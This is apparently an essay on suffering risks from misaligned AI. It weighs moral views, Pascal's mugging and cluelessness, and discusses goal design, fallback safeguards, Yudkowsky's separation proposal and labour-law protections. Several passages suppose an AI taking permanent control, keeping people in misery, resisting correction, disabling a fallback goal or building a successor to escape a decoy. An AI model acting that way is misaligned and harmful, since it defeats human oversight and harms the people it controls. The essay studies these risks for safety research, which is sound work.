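Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most hospital patients with serious illnesses said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients were predicting how they would feel and could have been wrong, but some people already living with severe conditions have chosen voluntary euthanasia in countries that allow it. If a life can be worse than death, a world full of such lives can be worse than an empty one. An AI that was using people might even prevent them from choosing death, because it would lose a worker or part of its score if they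 died.

Moral views differ mainly over how bad extinction would be. Suppose a good future would contain 10²⁰ people living happy lives, and two disasters could replace it. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today and prevent all those happy lives. In the other disaster, an AI would keep 10²⁰ people in misery. As before, each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable one as −1.

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. For them, extinction means losing 10²⁰ happy lives, and the AI's use of people is twice as bad because it replaces those lives with miserable ones. Prioritarians think helping people matters more the worse off they are, so they might give a miserable life a thousand times the weight of a happy one. Others accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy person is at best neutral. On that view, the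 only loss from extinction is the 8 billion lives it cuts short.

| Moral view | Loss from extinction | Loss from the use of people | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 |
| Prioritarian, with a weight of 1,000 | 10²⁰ | 1,001 × 10²⁰ | 1,001 |
| Asymmetry | 8 × 10⁹ | 10²⁰ | About 12.5 billion |

If both disasters were equally easy to prevent, these ratios would determine which deserved priority. If extinction has a probability of 10%, it is 12.5 times as likely as this s-risk on the first invented estimate from the earlier calculation (1 in 125) and 5 million times as likely on the second (1 in 50 million). On both estimates, classical utilitarians should put extinction first and people who accept the Asymmetry should put the s-risk first, but for prioritarians the answer depends on which estimate is right.

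Lexical views put preventing the worst suffering before everything else and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Most people are probably less extreme. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares how much weight people give to suffering by asking about trades, such as whether they would accept one extra case of kidney stones in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love.

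All these views have awkward consequences. Classical utilitarians must accept any amount of misery if enough happiness cannot be achieved without it. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in wretched conditions, and many readers sympathise with the residents who leave. A lexical view implies that the city's arrangement is wrong, but also that painlessly ending a world of happy people would be an improvement if it spared one person from torture.

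The Asymmetry also has a problem. Suppose it is neutral to create Clara with either a good life or a much better one. If each option is exactly as good as not creating her, the two must be equally good, yet the second life is plainly better for Clara. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory around this kind of neutrality.

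People who think in terms of rights may refuse to add up lives. Forcing someone to suffer with no way out violates their rights, however many other people are happy. But killing everyone violates rights too, and there is no obvious way to weigh one wrong against the other. Rights are also a reason to object to an AI that keeps contented people as pets, though that would not be an s-risk. They give us a good reason to oppose the use of people, but little help in deciding how much effort to move from preventing extinction to preventing use.

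Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct might prefer work that all of them support. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this favours reducing s-risks, because severe suffering is bad on most moral views, while they differ on what makes a future good. However, people who agree that severe suffering is bad can still disagree about whether preventing it should come first.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that moral uncertainty favors preventing extinction over preventing s-risks, because if humans survive, they can work out what matters and act on it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that humans would lose that chance just as completely if an AI permanently took power from them and caused an s-risk. This is a fair reply, but it only shows that both disasters would destroy humanity's options. People who want to keep those options open would still have more reason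 to prevent the more probable disaster.

### Can a very unlikely disaster deserve priority?

One large attempt to rank the dangers of AI left out s-risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk. Assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years.

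None of the 24 is an s-risk. The closest is "AI welfare and rights", which covers the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. Saeri and colleagues left its ratings out of their main figures because the harm scale covered only people and institutions, and they warn readers not to conclude from the low ratings that experts thought the subject unimportant. The scale's top level ran from a million deaths to an existential threat, so an expert who feared something worse than extinction could not record that. The study is therefore poor evidence about how likely experts think s-risks are, but it suggests that s-risks are easy to overlook.

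One expert put the probability that the risk to AI welfare would not materialize above 99.999%, but thought that if people did build systems that could suffer, doing so might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has.

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can make almost anything seem urgent. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that, if you refuse, he will use magic to torture 10³⁰ people. Even if you think there is only a 1 in 10²⁵ chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of victims is 100,000, so the multiplication implies that you should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is lower, he can offset that by naming a bigger number.

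Some decision theorists conclude that it is irrational to prioritize an arbitrarily small chance of a vast harm over a much more likely but smaller harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that s-risks are improbable enough for such theorists to dismiss, though it does not claim that they are highly probable. The comparison with Pascal's mugger is also unfair in one respect, because he can raise the stakes just by speaking, whereas the number of people an AI could use depends on physics and on the AI's goal.

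Someone who ignores any risk with odds below one in a million would ignore this s-risk at the low estimate of 1 in 50 million, but not at the high estimate of 1 in 125. Their decision would also depend on how finely they divided up the risks. A hundred separate s-risks with odds of 1 in 10 million each would all fall below the threshold, although the chance that at least one of them happened would be about 1 in 100,000. It makes more sense to ask whether s-risks as a whole deserve attention, and then how much of that attention should go to AI that uses people as a means.

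An individual may have very little chance of preventing even a fairly likely disaster. If a research project reduces a 1 in 125 risk by a thousandth, it has a 1 in 125,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If it reduces a 1 in 50 million risk by the same proportion, the chance is 1 in 50 billion. Some people would be happy to spend a career on the first project but would regard the second as a case of Pascal's mugging.

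Sotala and Gloor partly defend maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejected the rule because extinction is possible whatever we do, which he thought implied that we might as well enjoy ourselves while we can. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so people following maximin would try to prevent those. That answers Bostrom's objection, but maximin still ignores probability, so anyone who followed it strictly would have to give their wallet to a mugger who made a terrible enough threat, however unlikely the mugger was to carry it out.

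### Can anyone predict the effects?

The results of work on the distant future also depend on countless events nobody can foresee, a problem known as "cluelessness". For example, a campaign for better treatment of workers under AI managers might lead companies to switch to robots sooner. That would shorten the period in which an AI needed human labour, but it would also take away the workers' bargaining power. It is hard to say whether the campaign would make this s-risk more or less likely.

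DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that people do not need to trace effects through millions of years if they can influence which of several lasting states the world enters. Suppose a reform improves how companies treat workers, but its effect shrinks by a tenth each year. After a century, about 1/38,000 of the effect is left. Suppose another reform makes it one percentage point less likely that an AI will take permanent control with a goal that rewards misery. The benefit of avoiding that future would not wear off, because the AI would have protected its goal for as long as it existed. Reformers would need to predict the second reform's effects only until an AI took control.

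This reply works well when an AI's goal refers to people, because the AI would go on using them for as long as it kept the goal. It works less well when an AI uses people for their labour, which it would probably stop needing within decades. DiGiovanni also concedes that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are prone to s-risks, or to stop the world drifting into a bad one.

Another approach is to help future people, who will know more, deal with the problem themselves. They would benefit from existing research on the causes of severe suffering and from strong norms against risking it. But they would have less time, and if an AI had already taken control, it would be too late for them to use what they knew.

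### Better goals and limits on simulation

An AI would have the clearest incentive to use people on an astronomical scale if its goal were to increase the total of their responses without limit. Developers could avoid rewarding AIs for such totals, but the obvious alternatives have flaws.

- An average removes the reward for multiplying people but creates one for getting rid of low scorers.
- A cap, such as counting only the first 10 billion people, removes the reward for adding more. The AI might still keep some spare people in case it had miscounted.
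- Counting only people who were alive when training ended removes the reward for breeding or copying anyone. The AI might still keep those people in misery, but 8 billion victims would have to suffer for hundreds of thousands of years before the total became astronomical.

These changes would require little of developers, and any of them would make suffering on an astronomical scale less likely if the AI learned exactly what its developers rewarded. But developers choose only the reward, and the AI may learn a different goal. A system rewarded for average approval across a fixed group of users might still learn the goal of getting as much approval as possible.

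Limits on simulating people would address a different danger. A law could forbid running an emulation of a person without consent, or running any simulation detailed enough to be conscious. Nobody could reliably enforce the ban on conscious simulations today, because nobody knows how much detail consciousness requires. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and computational basis of suffering, which would help lawmakers decide which simulations to forbid. They also mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would feel better or worse but never bad. If such minds are possible, a law could permit only that kind.

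A misaligned AI that controlled the world would ignore any such law. The law might still help if it stopped companies from collecting detailed brain scans or developing the software to run them, since the AI would then have to do that work itself. But that would only delay a superintelligence. The law would do more to protect emulations from the companies and governments that might exploit them.

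### Keeping an AI far from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes a safeguard against any AI that would cause something worse than quick extinction. He recommends that developers choose a design so different from such an AI that no small error could turn one into the other. An AI that contained a complete measure of human values would fail this test because of the reversed-sign error. It could also be dangerous without any error, because the most effective threat for another agent trying to extort something from it would be to bring about whatever that measure ranked lowest.

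Yudkowsky explains why an obvious fix, adding a decoy, would not work. Developers could make the AI treat some harmless object, such as paper bearing a particular string of characters, as the worst thing in the universe. If its goal were then reversed, it would cover the universe with these papers instead of bringing about what people fear most. But the AI would realise that the only reason anyone had to make the papers was that it hated them. It could best avoid them by building a successor that didn't care about them, which would remove the decoy. Yudkowsky also considers using something that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI had a reason to keep caring about it. Developers would then have to make the AI care about it only a little, or it would neglect everything else.

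Yudkowsky prefers an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. Such an AI does not need a description of the worst possible future to avoid it. If it learns from examples, people can label both death and everything worse than death "bad", so its goal does not single out the worse fates.

He thinks developers can more realistically keep this kind of distance from fates worse than death than from extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34, so engineers can only try to prevent the error. But few goals would lead an AI to create something worse than extinction, so developers may be able to stay away from all of them.

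The proposal is harder to apply to today's AI systems than it may have seemed in 2017. Many models are now trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes descriptions of what people fear more than death. Developers can't easily remove that information, but they can still try to keep it from shaping a model's goals.

Withholding knowledge of what people dread most would also do little to stop an AI from using people as a means. An AI rewarded for relieving distress does not need that knowledge, because it can already earn more by making people miserable first. A ban on unapproved effects would be much more useful, since the AI could not breed people or worsen their lives unless its operators agreed. The idea of distance also helps if developers apply it to what a goal rewards. A goal of total relief is very close to one that rewards misery, while a goal of repairing a bridge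 is far from it.

Sotala and Gloor suggest adding safeguards that would limit the damage if alignment failed. One is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the AI's main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. It might only give people time to solve alignment properly. Developers would have to agree on the criteria and make sure the fallback took over at the right moment. They would also have to choose the fallback goal carefully. If the goal were to reduce suffering, for example, a rival AI might create suffering to control the AI that had that goal.

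A fallback would be useless if the AI disabled it, so it is more promising as protection against developers' mistakes in specifying a goal than against an AI that is already resisting control.

### Protecting people whom algorithms manage

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them, and it forbids platforms from processing data about their emotional state. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026.

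The rule about dismissal should help workers now, if the human does more than approve whatever the software recommends. The rule about emotions could have mixed effects, because a platform that can't track distress can't learn to exploit it or detect when its targets are making people miserable.

Neither rule would restrain an AI that was stronger than the government enforcing it. Such laws could still reduce the risk indirectly, by keeping people in the habit of overruling software and by making companies slower to give it control of their workers. These are modest benefits against an s-risk, and a better reason to support the directive is that it protects the people it covers today.

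### Could partial success at alignment make things worse?

Some s-risk researchers worry that alignment work itself could end in a near miss, since partial progress could make extinction less likely but severe suffering more likely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that an AI that reliably obeyed its owner would obey a cruel one, and that an AI with ordinary human values might fill space with digital minds without much care for whether they suffered. It concludes that alignment work is probably not "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. Sotala and Gloor are more optimistic. They expect an AI that shared human values to prevent astronomical suffering, because most people do not want it.

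Suppose a new method reduced the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of this s-risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. The first change is 10,000 times as large as the second. On the ratios given earlier, classical utilitarians and the prioritarians should welcome the method, while people who accept the Asymmetry should oppose it.

But this calculation assumes that without alignment research, AIs would have goals unrelated to people. That seems unlikely. If alignment research stopped, companies would still train AIs on human writing and human approval, and fewer people would be looking for the flaws. The worry would be more convincing if alignment research were the main reason that AIs learned about people.

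Even an AI that had learned human values only roughly would probably have learned that people hate agony, since few human preferences are stronger or more widely shared. It might still fail to recognise suffering in an unfamiliar kind of mind, such as an edited emulation, whose suffering would be harder to detect than a living human's.

How long a near miss lasted would depend on whether people could correct the AI. If it allowed its developers to switch it off or change its goal, the suffering could end as soon as someone noticed. If it had learned human values badly and also resisted correction, the suffering might never end. This risk is a good reason to work on making AIs correctable before trying to give them a complete account of human values. Yudkowsky similarly argues, though for different reasons, that an early AI should not try to learn human values in general.

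It is a much weaker reason to oppose alignment research as a whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that groups with different priorities can waste their efforts by cancelling each other out, as when one lobbies for space exploration and another against it. Researchers who fear extinction and researchers who fear s-risks would do the same if one group promoted alignment and the other obstructed it. Both groups could support work on AIs that accept correction.

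### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Ordinary alignment work may already cover most of this risk, because an AI that never takes control can't use people on a vast scale. If alignment research prevented 90% of takeovers, work aimed specifically at stopping AI from using people could help only in the remaining 10%.

The usual reply is that so few people work on s-risks that the best opportunities may still be available. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than solving alignment completely, since steering an AI's preferences only roughly might be enough to prevent a particular catastrophe. But it also notes that special effort is worthwhile only on problems that other people would not solve anyway.

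Some problems with approval-seeking AI probably fail that test. A company that sells a chatbot has reason to stop it flattering people too much, because customers notice and complain. The company has much less reason to study what the chatbot would do if it could create its own users, or cause the distress it is rewarded for relieving. A small group could study those questions without waiting for a general solution to alignment.

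The case for priority is weaker when this risk is compared with other s-risks. If most future minds are digital, most future suffering may be digital too, and much of it could occur in software that is nothing like a person. Someone trying to reduce suffering as much as possible might do better to study which programs can suffer. That research would also help protect emulated people, whereas research on human labour would do little for other digital minds.

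Conflict between AIs is another serious competitor for priority, because an AI that wanted to win a dispute might threaten to create suffering on a vast scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a proposal to give an AI a "surrogate goal", which is something harmless that the AI cares about enough that other agents would threaten it instead of people. If negotiations failed and an opponent carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, and designers would similarly have to stop the AI from deciding that it would be better off without the extra goal.

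An AI that used people as a means would cause only as much suffering as that use involved, but a sadist with the same power would try to cause more. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence that sadism tends to occur alongside narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, which suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI whose creators tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy to run as they please. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, that would be about 8,000 planets or galaxies. Stronger security at AI companies and limits on any one person's control over their systems would reduce the danger from sadists, and would also make it harder for a ruler to run labour camps with an obedient AI.

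For people who want to reduce expected suffering over the whole future, these alternatives look at least as important as AI that uses people as a means. The main exception is an AI with an unlimited goal that requires human responses, since few other s-risks involve an AI with such a direct reason to keep creating victims.

The comparison changes for people who reject longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a leading moral priority. They may give little weight to 10²⁰ hypothetical people, but they still care about themselves, their children and everyone else alive today. They would consider it a disaster if AI made billions of people work in misery for 20 years, even if the practice then ended and the numbers never grew.

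Without those two conditions, the earlier calculation requires only that a misaligned AI gains control, that people are useful to it, and that using them involves severe suffering. With the same invented values, the odds range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, instead of from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 125. These figures are no more reliable than the originals, but they show how much of the improbability comes from requiring an astronomical scale.

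The stakes are also much smaller without the astronomical numbers, so this danger has to be weighed like any other against war, disease and the possibility that an AI will kill everyone. Someone who thinks that two decades of misery followed by death would be worse than an immediate death has a reason to care which happens, but for most purposes they would want to prevent the same takeover.

Concern for living people could also bring new supporters to work on s-risks, since people fear more easily for their own families than for digital minds in another galaxy. But it might distort that work if people who joined because they feared human labour camps neglected digital minds, whose suffering would be harder to picture and perhaps far greater. Living people and digital minds would also need different safeguards. A cap on the number of people whose approval an AI counted would do nothing for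 the billions of living people already below the cap. Keeping power stations and robot factories under human control would protect them better.
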